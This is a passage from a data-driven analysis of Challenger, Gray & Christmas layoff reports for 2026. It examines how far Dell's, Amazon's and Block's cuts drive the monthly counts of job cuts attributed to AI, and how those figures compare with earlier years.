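Outsiders can't add up the 15,341 job cuts that Challenger attributed to AI in March 2026 because they have no list of the employers. But Dell, the Texas computer maker behind most of the technology sector's cuts that month, publishes the size of its workforce. Based on those figures and Challenger's tables, Dell appears to account for more than two thirds of the AI total.

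### The reasons for March's cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026) divides the March cuts among 17 reasons. The table shows the largest reasons and Contract Loss, which was small in March but large over the quarter.

| Reason | March 2026 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 15,341 | 27,645 |
| Closing | 13,931 | 37,405 |
| Restructuring | 8,726 | 37,916 |
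| Market/Economic Conditions | 6,597 | 45,103 |
| Cost-Cutting | 6,514 | 15,982 |
| Acquisition/Merger | 3,693 | 7,534 |
| Contract Loss | 401 | 31,817 |
| All other reasons | 5,417 | 13,960 |
| Total | 60,620 | 217,362 |

AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in March but ranked fifth for the quarter, with about 13% of the cuts. More than half of the quarter's AI-attributed cuts came in March.

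Contract Loss was the fourth most cited reason for job cuts in the quarter, although it accounted for almost none in March. UPS, which was delivering less for Amazon, cut 30,000 jobs in January, and those cuts probably make up nearly the whole category.

### What Dell reported

Challenger wrote that the 18,720 technology cuts in March came "primarily" from a workforce reduction in Dell's latest annual filing.

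Dell Technologies reported about 97,000 employees as of January 30, 2026, in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the detailed annual report that companies listed in the United States submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It had reported about 108,000 a year earlier. According to CRN's *Dell Has Reduced Its Workforce By 27 Percent*, Dell filed the new figure on March 16, more than six weeks after its fiscal year ended.

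The fall of 11,000 is the difference between two rounded headcounts, and it may be quite far from the number of people Dell laid off. As FOX 10 Phoenix's *More tech layoffs* points out, Dell did not separate layoffs from positions it left open. Dell presumably also hired some people during the year, in which case more than 11,000 left. Some may have left with Secureworks, a cybersecurity business that Dell sold on February 3, 2025, three days after the earlier headcount. Both headcounts are worldwide, and Dell does not give the American share of the reduction.

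Dell's explanation for the smaller workforce doesn't mention AI. The company wrote that it had stayed committed to disciplined cost management and had taken measures including "employee reorganizations, limitation of external hiring, and other actions" to align its investments with its priorities. CFO Dive quoted this passage just below Challenger's AI figures, without noting that it doesn't mention AI. Dell had used almost the same words a year earlier, after its headcount fell from about 120,000 to 108,000, a drop Reuters covered in *Dell's workforce drops 10% in fiscal 2025*.

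Elsewhere in the 10-K, Dell comes closer to connecting AI with its costs. It calls AI the next wave of innovation and writes that through each wave it tries to "reduce costs by leveraging new technology to optimize business processes". Dell doesn't claim that AI has allowed it to manage with fewer people, though a reader could take the passage that way. Its other references to AI are mostly about the products it sells and the legal and security risks of using the technology.

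Dell's accounts give only limited support to Andy Challenger's idea that companies are moving money from jobs to AI. Selling and administrative expenses fell by $536 million, mainly because Dell had fewer employees. Research and development spending rose by $81 million and capital spending by $67 million, but Dell does not report how much of either went to AI. Dell also sells AI servers, and those sales rose from $9.3 billion to $24.7 billion in a year. It had to buy more components to build them, but its cash from operations more than doubled to $11.2 billion, so it is hard to argue that it needed to cut salaries to pay for the components.

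His other explanation, that AI can take over coding, might account for part of the reduction. Dell's research and development department, which spends most of its budget on software, accounted for $130 million (23%) of the year's $569 million in severance charges, up from 6% two years earlier. That increase would be expected if AI were starting to replace programmers, but it could have other causes. More than half of the severance charges were for sales, marketing and administrative staff.

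Dell's workforce was also shrinking at about the same rate before the latest year. CRN's figure of a 27% fall over three years implies that Dell had about 133,000 employees in early 2023. Its headcount then fell by about 10% in each of the three years. If AI had begun replacing large numbers of Dell's staff in the latest year, the decline should have sped up, unless the earlier causes had faded.

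### Which reason Challenger gave Dell's cuts

Challenger's March report does not give the reason for Dell's cuts. Their place in the AI category is an inference from Challenger's tables, and it depends first on how many cuts Challenger counted.

If "primarily" means more than half, Challenger counted at least 9,361 cuts at Dell. The full 11,000 would be 59% of the technology total, which is consistent with "primarily".

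The state figures also suggest a number of about 11,000. Dell did not break down its reduction by location, so Challenger would have listed the cuts at its headquarters in Round Rock, Texas. Texas had 15,793 cuts in March, compared with 1,560 in January and February combined. California was next with 6,929, so only the Texas total was large enough to include a single entry of 11,000.

Subtracting 11,000 cuts at Dell would still leave 4,793 in Texas, far more than in the previous two months. Either other Texas employers also announced large cuts or Challenger counted more than 11,000 at Dell. The Texas total is evidence of how many cuts Challenger counted at Dell, not of the reason it recorded for them. Challenger could have listed them under any reason with a total large enough to include them.

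Challenger attributed only 6,514 cuts to Cost-Cutting in March and 8,726 to Restructuring, the two reasons that best fit Dell's wording. Neither total is large enough to include 11,000 Dell cuts, or even 9,361. If Challenger put all of Dell's cuts under one reason, that reason must have been AI or Closing.

Challenger is unlikely to have counted Dell's 11,000 cuts as closings. Dell did not attribute its smaller workforce to closing sites, and counting the cuts that way would leave only 2,931 for all other closures in the country in March, compared with an average of about 11,700 closing cuts a month in January and February. Subtracting the 11,000 from the AI total instead leaves 4,341, close to February's 4,680.

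The industry figures are also evidence that the March AI total includes at least some of Dell's cuts. Without Dell, the technology sector had about 7,720 cuts in March. Even if Challenger attributed all of those to AI, another 7,621 AI-attributed cuts would have to come from other industries. That is possible, since financial companies announced 5,114 cuts in March and drug companies 5,356. But Challenger didn't name any company outside technology that had cited AI, and it had attributed only 12,304 cuts to AI across all industries in January and February.

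The inference would fail if Challenger counted far fewer than 11,000 cuts at Dell, perhaps because it left out unfilled positions or the sale of Secureworks. "Primarily" could mean only that Dell was the largest single source of technology cuts. A Dell entry of 5,000, for example, could fit under Restructuring or Cost-Cutting, but something else would then have to explain most of the jump in Texas.

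It would also fail if Challenger had split Dell's cuts between reasons. Challenger could have put 5,000 under Cost-Cutting and 6,000 under Restructuring without exceeding either category's total. That would leave 4,240 cuts in the two categories for all other employers, compared with an average of about 19,300 a month in January and February. A split that put some of the cuts under AI would fit the tables more easily.

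Challenger's treatment of Dell a year earlier is another reason for caution. Dell's headcount had fallen by 12,000, but Challenger does not seem to have listed that many cuts in Texas. KTBB's *Texas job market was feeling DOGE's pinch. Then tariffs hit* (2025), a radio station's summary of a Houston Chronicle story, reports 17,160 cuts in the state for the first quarter of 2025, including 8,242 at service companies. The remaining 8,900 or so, across all other industries, are too few to include Dell's whole reduction. Challenger may have ignored the fall, counted only part of it or entered it later. So it doesn't necessarily count the full difference each time a company reports a smaller workforce.

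Challenger counted only 75 AI-attributed job cuts across all employers in the first half of 2025, so it cannot have attributed Dell's reduction that year to AI. If it attributed Dell's 2026 reduction to AI, it drew a different conclusion from nearly identical wording.

Dell may have linked its cuts to AI in a statement outside the 10-K, or Challenger's staff may have read the references to modernization and new technology as meaning AI. Under Challenger's definitions, such an indirect reference would better fit "Technological Update (possibly AI)", but the March table does not include that label.

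It is still likely that most or all of Dell's cuts are in the AI total. The totals for one sector, one state and one reason were each large enough to include a single very large entry, and counting Dell's cuts under other reasons would leave unusually few other cuts there. If Dell's cuts are in the AI total, the largest cut attributed to AI in March came from a company that did not give AI as the reason in the document Challenger used.

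### How much the ranking depends on Dell

Assuming that Challenger filed 11,000 Dell cuts under AI, it is easy to calculate what would have happened if it had treated them differently.

| Treatment of Dell's 11,000 cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Share of March total | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All under AI | 15,341 | 25.3% | Artificial Intelligence |
| Left out of the count | 4,341 | 8.7% | Closing |
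| All under Restructuring | 4,341 | 7.2% | Restructuring |
| Half under AI, half under Restructuring | 9,841 | 16.2% | Restructuring |

If Challenger had left out the 11,000 cuts it counted at Dell, the national total for March would have been 49,620, up 3% from February instead of 25%. AI would have ranked fifth among the reasons for cuts that month, as it did for the quarter. The effect on the total is the same whatever reason Challenger gave for Dell's cuts.

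Without Dell, the AI total for the quarter would fall from 27,645 to 16,645. AI would still rank fifth, but only 663 cuts ahead of Cost-Cutting. Moving Dell's cuts to Restructuring would make Restructuring the leading reason for the quarter, ahead of Market/Economic Conditions. The 11,000 cuts would also be about 11% of all the cuts Challenger had attributed to AI since 2023.

AI's lead over Closing in March was so small that Dell's cuts could have decided the ranking even if the inference is not exactly right. If Challenger attributed at least 1,411 of Dell's 11,000 cuts (about 13%) to AI, AI would have ranked below Closing without them.

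The same threshold applies to jobs abroad. If the AI total includes all 11,000 Dell cuts and more than 13% of them were outside the United States, removing only those foreign jobs would put Closing first, as long as the Closing total stayed the same. Dell earned about 45% of its revenue abroad and has factories in six other countries, so the foreign share was probably above 13%. Closing might well have led in March in a count limited to American jobs.

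## How March compares with other months and years

Dell probably accounts for most of the rise in announced job cuts from February to March 2026. The 78% fall since March 2025 is entirely due to fewer government job cuts.

### The fall from March 2025

Challenger, Gray & Christmas listed 216,915 government job cuts in March 2025, 79% of the month's total, and only 1,127 in March 2026. Excluding government, cuts rose 2%, from 58,325 to 59,493. First-quarter cuts fell 56% from a year earlier with government included and 1% without it.

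The table extends this comparison to other periods. The April figures are calculated from CME Group's totals for January to April, while the January to August comparison comes directly from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026).

| Announced cuts excluding government | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 159,282 | 155,599 | −2% |
| March | 58,325 | 59,493 | +2% |
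| First quarter | 217,607 | 215,092 | −1% |
| April | 102,659 | 74,238 | −28% |
| January to August | 597,089 | 507,685 | −15% |

Andy Challenger said in the March report that, without the federal layoffs, announcements in 2026 were "closely following the pattern of 2025". That fairly described the first-quarter totals but was no longer true a month later.

The adjustment is rough, partly because Challenger's Government category also includes state and local employers, as Challenger, Gray & Christmas noted in the May report. Subtracting the category therefore removes some ordinary cuts unrelated to the federal layoffs.

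The comparison also still includes some cuts at private companies and non-profits affected by the federal reductions, which Challenger records under a separate reason, DOGE Downstream Impact. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* lists 20,976 of these cuts outside government in 2025 through September, an average of about 2,300 a month. Challenger recorded none in March 2026. If March 2025 had an average number, removing them as well would raise the 2% increase to 6%.

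Excluding government cuts still leaves other unusual events in the comparison. Retailers announced 57,084 cuts in the first quarter of 2025 and 8,894 a year later. Transportation cuts rose from 4,017 to 32,241, almost entirely because of UPS. The non-government totals for the two quarters are almost the same partly because large, unrelated changes offset each other. Without UPS's 30,000 cuts, the non-government total for the first quarter of 2026 would be 15% lower than a year earlier. Without the 11,000 cuts that Challenger seems to have counted at Dell, the non-government total for March would be 17% lower than a year earlier.

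Using 2024 as the baseline also avoids the problem, because it came before the federal layoffs. In its May report, Challenger found 2026 and 2024 "roughly even", with 397,755 cuts through May 2026 against 385,859 in the same period of 2024. The 217,362 cuts in the first quarter of 2026 were about 16% below the same quarter of 2024, though 5% above the first-quarter average since 1989. By any of these comparisons, March 2026 was part of a fairly ordinary quarter for announced job cuts, with no collapse in layoffs, despite the 78% fall, and no start of a new wave.

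The federal layoffs kept distorting comparisons for the rest of the year. CBS News' October 1 headline, *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026), was accurate about announced cuts, but government accounted for about three quarters of the decline through August.

A large fall from the previous year can also be unrelated to government cuts. *US Job Cuts Rise in August* (Taborda, 2026), a page that also carries later updates, reports that announced cuts in October 2026 were 71% lower than a year earlier. That fall was almost as steep as the one in March, but the reason was the high total of 153,074 in October 2025, when Amazon and other companies announced large cuts.

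### The two cumulative totals

The annual figures and later reports confirm that the web version's total of 99,470 AI-attributed cuts since 2023 is right and the press release's 107,094 is wrong. Challenger counted 12,742 AI-attributed cuts in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025, according to Eastern Mirror's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026). Subtracting both from the firm's total of 71,825 at the end of 2025 leaves 4,247 for 2023. The sum is then:

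4,247 + 12,742 + 54,836 + 27,645 = 99,470

The last number covers the first quarter of 2026. The 2023 figure is only what remains of the 71,825, so this sum would not reveal an error in that total. A better check is to subtract the AI-attributed cuts for 2026 in each later report from its cumulative total, which should always give the same number for the end of 2025.

| Source | Since 2023 | 2026 to date | Implied total at end of 2025 |
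|---|---|---|---|
| March press release | 107,094 | 27,645 | 79,449 |
| March web post | 99,470 | 27,645 | 71,825 |
| June report | 173,568 | 101,743 | 71,825 |
| July report | 184,538 | 112,713 | 71,825 |
| November figures | 214,218 | 142,393 | 71,825 |

Only the press release gives the wrong total, 107,094, for job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. As a result, it also overstates AI's share of all cuts over that period, at 3.7%. The correct total gives 3.4%, slightly below the 3.5% that Challenger, Gray & Christmas published on the web. Neither error affects the March figure of 15,341.

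### AI-attributed cuts from 2023 to November 2026

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,247 | 721,677 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 12,742 | 761,358 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
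| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September 2026 | about 3,900 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October 2026 | about 1,300 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

The September and October figures for AI are estimates. The November and year-to-date figures come from 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Challenger's report. Subtracting November's cuts and the total through August from the year-to-date figure leaves 5,226 cuts for September and October together. The site reported that November's AI total was more than 16 times October's, so October's was at most 1,312 and September's at least 3,914.

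Employers attributed more job cuts to AI in March 2026 than in any earlier month except October 2025, when the total was 31,039. The March total was also higher than the AI total for all of 2024.

The earlier monthly figures are very uneven. About 3,900 of the 4,247 cuts in 2023 came in May, the category's first month. In 2025 the monthly total fell from 10,300 in July to zero in August, then rose to 7,000 in September. After peaking in October, it was down to 142 by December. These swings probably reflect a handful of big announcements. The numbers would be much smoother if AI were steadily displacing workers across thousands of companies and those companies were announcing it.

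The annual totals are less erratic, and they rise every year. Some of that growth must come from changes in employers' wording and Challenger's labels. The federal layoffs also inflated the 2025 total, which exaggerates the rise in AI's share between 2025 and 2026. Leaving out the government cuts through August 2025 raises AI's share for that year from 4.5% to 6%. Government cuts were so few in 2026 that removing them barely changes that year's 21%. With these cuts removed, AI's share in 2026 is about three and a half times its 2025 share, down from more than four and a half times.

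AI was the leading reason for five months in a row, from March to July. It fell to fourth in August, behind restructuring, market and economic conditions, and closings. Market and economic conditions led in September, according to 李's Chinese report on that month's figures, *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*. AI accounted for about 3% of the cuts in October, too small a share to have led. In November it was second, again behind market and economic conditions, after a rise that came mostly from companies outside technology.

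The drop in AI-attributed cuts after July is hard to explain. Technology companies had been the main ones citing AI, and in August they announced only 6,103 cuts, their lowest monthly total of the year to that point. But in September they announced 10,799, more than the 9,867 in July, while September's AI total was little more than a third of July's. So a lull in technology layoffs can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the companies cutting jobs in September had other reasons, or had the same reasons and did not mention AI, but the monthly totals would be the same in either case.

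### Why the monthly share is volatile

AI's share of announced job cuts can rise while AI-attributed cuts fall, if total cuts fall faster. This happened twice in the first seven months of 2026. From January to February, AI-attributed cuts fell by 39% and total cuts by 55%, so AI's share rose from 7% to 10%. From June to July, AI-attributed cuts fell by 22% and total cuts by 27%, so the share rose from 31% to 33%. July had a higher AI share than March (33% compared with 25%) but fewer AI-attributed cuts.

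AI-attributed cuts rose by 40% from March to April, but total cuts rose by 38%, so AI's share of the total hardly changed.

One employer's cuts can change AI's share of the total even when they are unrelated to AI. UPS's 30,000 cuts, which stemmed from its contract with Amazon, made up more than a quarter of January's total, and Challenger appears to have filed them under Contract Loss. Without them, AI's share in January would have been 9.7%, the same as in February, and there would have been no rise between the two months.

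If Challenger had attributed 15,341 cuts to AI in March 2025, as it did in March 2026, AI's share would have been under 6%, because federal layoffs helped push that month's total to 275,240. AI would have been far from the leading reason, and the firm would presumably have written a different headline.

When a large employer does cite AI, its cuts raise both the AI count and the total. In August 2026, AI accounted for 3,462 of 52,881 cuts, or 7%. Announcements of 15,000 cuts are not rare, and one more that month citing AI would have raised the share to 27% and made AI the leading reason. If Challenger had filed the same cuts under Restructuring, AI's share would have fallen to 5%.

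A jump in cuts at one small industry can also affect a month's AI total. FinTech (financial technology) companies announced 672 cuts in the first quarter of 2026, then 5,731 in May alone. Challenger said most of the May cuts cited AI, so they could make up as much as 15% of that month's record AI total.

The ranking is even less stable than the share, because it also depends on how employers describe their other cuts. AI came first in July with 10,970 cuts but second in November with 20,992, because market and economic conditions accounted for about 25,000 that month. AI's lead was narrow in some months. In June, Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 14,029 cuts to AI and 12,470 to market and economic conditions, so leaving out one AI announcement of 1,600 cuts would have changed the order. In May, however, AI led Closing by about 24,000 cuts, so only a very large error would have put Closing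 first.

Quarterly totals are less noisy than monthly ones, and they make March look less like a turning point. Challenger attributed 37,461 cuts to AI in the last quarter of 2025, 14% of the total, and 27,645 in the first quarter of 2026, or 13%. AI-attributed cuts therefore fell by about 26% between the two quarters, even though AI was the most cited reason in March.

The large increase came afterwards, in the second quarter, which had 74,098 AI-attributed cuts, or 33% of the total. More than half of them were in May. The third quarter had only about 18,300, or 14%, the same share as at the end of 2025. AI accounted for 19% of cuts in October and November combined, and nearly all of those were in November.

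## Technology layoffs in the first quarter of 2026

Technology companies announced 18,720 job cuts in March 2026 and 52,050 in the first quarter, more than any other industry in either period, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The quarterly total was 40% higher than a year earlier and the highest for a first quarter since 2023, when the sector announced 102,391 cuts.

Technology cuts rose, but employers outside technology and government announced 163,042 job cuts, 10% fewer than in the first quarter of 2025. The total for all industries, 217,362, was the lowest for a first quarter since 2022.

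| Month | Technology cuts, 2025 | Technology cuts, 2026 | AI-attributed cuts in all industries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7,488 | 22,291 | 7,624 |
| February | 14,554 | 11,039 | 4,680 |
| March | 15,055 | 18,720 | 15,341 |
| First quarter | 37,097 | 52,050 | 27,645 |

Most of the increase came in January, when Amazon announced 16,000 cuts. The whole sector's increase was 14,953, so without Amazon the quarter's total would have been 3% lower than a year earlier. This comparison is lopsided because it leaves in the large announcements of 2025, but it shows that a few decisions can produce a 40% rise. Amazon's cuts and the 11,000 that Challenger seems to have counted at Dell make up about half of the quarter's technology total.

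Even if all 27,645 cuts that Challenger attributed to AI had been at technology companies, 47% of the sector's cuts would have had some other reason (last column of the table).

The true share of technology cuts made for reasons other than AI must be higher, because some AI-attributed cuts were in other industries. Chemical companies announced 4,701 cuts in January, mainly at Dow, which cited a shift to AI and automation, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January* (2026). If Challenger attributed all of those to AI, at least 56% of the quarter's technology cuts had another reason.

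### Amazon

Amazon announced its 16,000 cuts on January 28 in a message to employees from Beth Galetti, its senior vice president for people experience and technology. The company cited an ongoing reorganization and did not specifically mention AI, according to CFO Dive (2026). Galetti wrote that Amazon would also "continue hiring and investing in strategic areas".

Challenger counted Amazon's cuts in January and wrote that they made up most of that month's technology total. Washington, Amazon's home state, had 19,526 cuts that month, up from 2,667 a year earlier. KRDO's *Last month was the worst January for job cut announcements since 2009* (2026) attributes about 40% of January's cuts across all industries to Amazon and UPS.

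Challenger can't have filed all 16,000 Amazon cuts under AI, because that category had only 7,624 cuts in January. It most likely filed them under restructuring, which had 20,044, since it described Amazon as restructuring its layers of management. Andy Challenger acknowledged that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said AI would lead to job cuts in the coming years, but thought this cut was "due more to over hiring and reducing layers than to the new technology".

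Challenger kept Amazon's cuts out of the AI category even though the company's chief executive had publicly linked AI to future job losses. That was a careful judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with how Challenger seems to have treated Dell two months later. It probably counted Dell's cuts as AI-related, although Dell's annual filing did not link AI to job losses.

Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, which together make up the 30,000 in press reports. Challenger's AI total for October was 31,039, large enough to include Amazon's cuts that month. If it did include them, Challenger attributed the October cuts to AI and the January cuts to a different reason.

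### Block

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, was the most explicit that quarter in attributing layoffs to AI. On February 26, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders in a letter that the company would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote (Kurtenbach, 2026). He added that a "significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more".

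Block expected to make most of the cuts before the end of March, according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, whereas Procter & Gamble's reductions were planned for 2030. Dorsey predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to the headline of Angelo (2026), *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*.

Challenger probably counted Block's cuts in February, under Technology. Block announced them two days before the end of the month, and CFO Dive named it among the companies behind the sector's high total through February. FinTech, which seems the natural category for a payments company, had only 110 cuts in February and 502 in March, and Financial had 648 in February. California, where Block is based, had 17,997 cuts in February, more than twice its January total.

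If Challenger counted Block's cuts under AI in February, they make up at least 85% of that month's AI total of 4,680. This is an inference, and Challenger could instead have counted them in March. Subtracting Dell's 11,000 from March's AI total leaves 4,341, just enough to include Block's cuts. But then some other employer would have to account for nearly all of February's AI-attributed cuts.

Dorsey said that Block was not in trouble, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that its gross profit had risen 24% to $2.87 billion. A collapse in business is therefore an unlikely reason for the layoffs, but Block could still have had more staff than it needed.

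Block's workforce had grown from 5,477 to 10,205 between its 2020 and 2025 fiscal years, so the layoffs would take it most of the way back to its 2020 size. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CFO Dive that AI had "probably played a minor role". He pointed to over-hiring and to a share price 75% below its peak. He accused the company of AI washing, or presenting ordinary cuts as the result of AI.

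The timing gives his argument some support. Less than three weeks before Dorsey's letter, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported smaller cuts with the stated aim of efficiency. Block had been restructuring since 2024 as its shares lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). The company's AI tools are unlikely to have improved enough in three weeks to turn a 10% cut into a 40% one. More likely, Block was already considering the larger cut, or its managers changed their minds about how far to go.

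Block had, however, invested heavily in AI and built its own tool, Goose, so Dorsey's AI explanation had some basis. Jack McCullough, who runs an association of finance chiefs, told CFO Dive that Block might be one of the clearest examples of a profitable company tying large layoffs to AI productivity. He also said that companies making this claim should explain which workflows they had automated and how much of the work had shifted.

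Dorsey's claim is partly a forecast about the roughly 6,000 people who remain. If Block keeps growing without refilling the posts, that would fit both his explanation and Gownder's, since an overstaffed company could do the same. Large-scale rehiring for the same work would count against both. Dorsey wrote that the company "may have gotten some of them wrong" in deciding which roles it needed, and that it had built in flexibility.

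### Meta, Oracle and Atlassian

The other cases are much harder to match to Challenger's figures. The firm wrote in its March report that Meta was laying off staff in Reality Labs, which makes its virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, as the company pivoted to AI, but it did not say how many jobs were cut.

Excluding Dell's cuts, Challenger counted about 7,720 technology job cuts in March, including any at Meta. If Challenger attributed Meta's cuts to AI, it could have counted at most 4,341 of them that month, a limit that also covered AI cuts at every other employer. It could also have counted some of Meta's cuts in an earlier month, when the technology totals were large enough to include more of them.

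Unlike Block, Meta was, by Challenger's description, shifting from one product line toward another. A headset engineer can lose a job in such a shift even if no AI system can design headsets. Challenger could reasonably classify such a cut under either AI or Restructuring, and its report does not show which it chose.

Oracle, which sells database software and cloud computing, reportedly began its layoffs in late March but had not released a total when Challenger published its report on April 2. Challenger may have counted some of them in March from WARN notices. If it waited for a company-wide figure, it would count the cuts in April or later.

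Texas, where Oracle has its headquarters, had 17,353 cuts in the first quarter and 24,677 from April to July. The later total could include a large reduction at Oracle or several at other Texas employers, so Challenger may have counted Oracle's layoffs late, but the state figures don't prove it. Challenger also did not give Oracle's reason for the layoffs, so there is no basis for treating them as AI-attributed just because they appeared in the same paragraph as Meta's pivot.

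Atlassian, an Australian company that makes project management software, did cite AI, according to the Chinese site 中财网. The site lists it with Block and the social media company Snap among technology firms that had announced large AI-related layoffs in 2026. It does not give the number or month of Atlassian's cuts, so they can't be placed in the first quarter from this source alone. Challenger counts cuts by "U.S.-based employers", so it would also have to decide whether to include those of an Australian company.

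Amazon and Block announced the quarter's two largest cuts among those with a number and a date. Only Block, whose cut was the smaller of the two, gave AI as the reason.

### Why technology companies were cutting jobs

In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February* (2026), Andy Challenger called AI "the big story" but also attributed the layoffs to regulatory concerns around the world, slower digital advertising, and the higher cost of employing people and raising money. The previous autumn, he had told reporters that some industries were still correcting after the pandemic hiring boom (Fortune, 2025).

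Pandemic hiring is the easiest of these causes to see in company records. Demand for online services jumped in 2020 and 2021, and technology companies hired as if it would last. Block, for example, nearly doubled its staff. A company that hired this way can cut thousands of jobs without any new technology, and it can delay the cuts for years if profits are good.

AI spending adds pressure to cut jobs even where AI does not replace workers. When a company builds a data center, it pays the cash up front but subtracts the cost from its reported profit over several years, as depreciation. Salaries reduce profit right away, so a company facing years of rising depreciation can protect its profit quickly by employing fewer people. When the April figures came out, Andy Challenger said technology companies were often citing their AI spending in their layoff announcements, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's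 *April job cuts up nearly 40%* (2026).

This explanation fits companies that build data centers, such as Amazon and Meta, better than it fits Block, which mostly writes software. Amazon was investing heavily in AI when it announced the January cuts. But Andy Challenger attributed those cuts to over-hiring and management layers, so the link between AI spending and a particular layoff is uncertain even at a company with a large AI budget.

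Investors can affect the size of a cut and how a company explains it. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after Dorsey's announcement. Challenger, Gray & Christmas had noted in the January report that the market seemed to be rewarding companies that mentioned AI.

A reaction like that gives managers a reason to announce one large reduction instead of many small ones. Before February, Block had been eliminating jobs on a rolling basis, often after annual performance reviews. Challenger could easily miss small cuts like these, but not 4,000 at once. Some of the rise in announced technology cuts could therefore come from companies making their cuts more visible, even if they cut no more jobs than before.

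Coding tools are the only one of these factors that involves AI doing the work of the people laid off. Such replacement is most plausible in the technology sector, because AI is good at writing code, which a computer can run and test. Still, there is little direct evidence of it in the first-quarter cases. Amazon didn't mention replacement, Meta was changing products, and Dorsey made a broad claim about running a company with fewer people.

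All these causes can affect the same company, which makes it hard to divide the cuts among them. Suppose a software company hired 1,000 people too many in 2021. Its shares have fallen, and a new coding tool now lets its engineers finish projects sooner. It cuts 1,500 jobs and cites AI. Without the tool, it might have cut 1,000 jobs, or it might have kept delaying and cut none. Challenger would count 1,500 AI-attributed cuts in either case.

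### The larger cuts of 2023

Technology companies announced 102,391 cuts in the first quarter of 2023, nearly twice as many as in the first quarter of 2026. Those cuts made up 38% of the total for all industries, compared with 24% in 2026. Other industries announced almost the same number in both quarters, with 168,025 cuts in 2023 and 165,312 in 2026.

Challenger attributed only 4,247 job cuts to AI across all industries in 2023, and it did not use the category until May of that year. If an employer had blamed AI for cuts in January 2023, Challenger would probably have recorded them under another reason.

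AI is unlikely to have caused many of the technology layoffs in early 2023. ChatGPT had come out only at the end of November 2022, and the AI tools of the time could not have taken over the work of tens of thousands of technology workers by March. Companies were cutting back because they had hired too many people and borrowing had become more expensive.

The technology sector can have very large layoffs without AI, so a high total in 2026 is weak evidence that AI was responsible. Judged by the number of cuts alone, a technological upheaval would have seemed more likely in 2023, when the total was higher.

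But the comparison doesn't show that the 2026 cuts had the same causes. The first-quarter total rose from 37,097 in 2025 to 52,050 in 2026, whereas cuts that only corrected for pandemic hiring should have faded as companies got back to the size they wanted. Some companies, including Block, had kept most of their pandemic hires until 2026, so part of the correction may have come late. AI spending and better coding tools are obvious possible causes of the other cuts, along with the advertising and financing pressures that Andy Challenger listed.

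The explanation companies gave for layoffs clearly changed between 2023 and 2026. In early 2023, a company that cut staff could say it had hired too many people, which meant admitting a mistake. In 2026 it could make the cuts sound like progress by saying that AI allowed it to work with fewer people. Andy Challenger, quoted in Fox Business' *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says* (2026), says that naming AI as the reason can attract investors but drive away current and future employees.

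### Technology cuts through November 2026

Challenger said in its March report that more technology layoffs were likely. The sector then announced 33,361 cuts in April and 38,242 in May, the highest figure for any month in two years (James, 2026, *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years*). Another 15,503 in June brought the second-quarter total to 87,106, almost half of the technology cuts for the year through November.

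From July to November, technology companies announced an average of about 7,900 cuts a month, less than half the first-quarter average of 17,350. Challenger's cumulative figures imply an October total of 5,576, the lowest of the year.

| Technology cuts from January through | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 37,097 | 52,050 | +40% |
| April | 64,118 | 85,411 | +33% |
| July | 89,251 | 149,023 | +67% |
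| August | 102,239 | 155,126 | +52% |
| October | 141,159 | 171,501 | +21% |
| November | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |

By the end of November, technology companies had announced 178,450 cuts, 26% of the total for all industries, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The increase over 2025 had shrunk from 67% in July to 16%, mostly in October, because the firm had counted 33,281 technology cuts in October 2025, when Amazon announced its earlier round of layoffs.

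*Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a somewhat higher tally, with about 196,000 technology workers affected by late October. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were the most prominent companies involved.

The AI category also became less closely tied to the technology sector. In May, CME Group listed 38,242 technology cuts and 38,579 cuts attributed to AI. Although the totals are close, they cannot represent the same set of cuts, because employers attributed most of that month's FinTech cuts to AI, and Challenger counts FinTech separately from technology.

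Technology companies announced 6,949 job cuts in November, while employers in all industries attributed 20,992 to AI. At least 14,043 of the AI-attributed cuts, or two thirds, therefore came from outside the technology sector. "These are consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies," Andy Challenger said in comments that Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) republished from The Hill.

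### Hiring plans in technology

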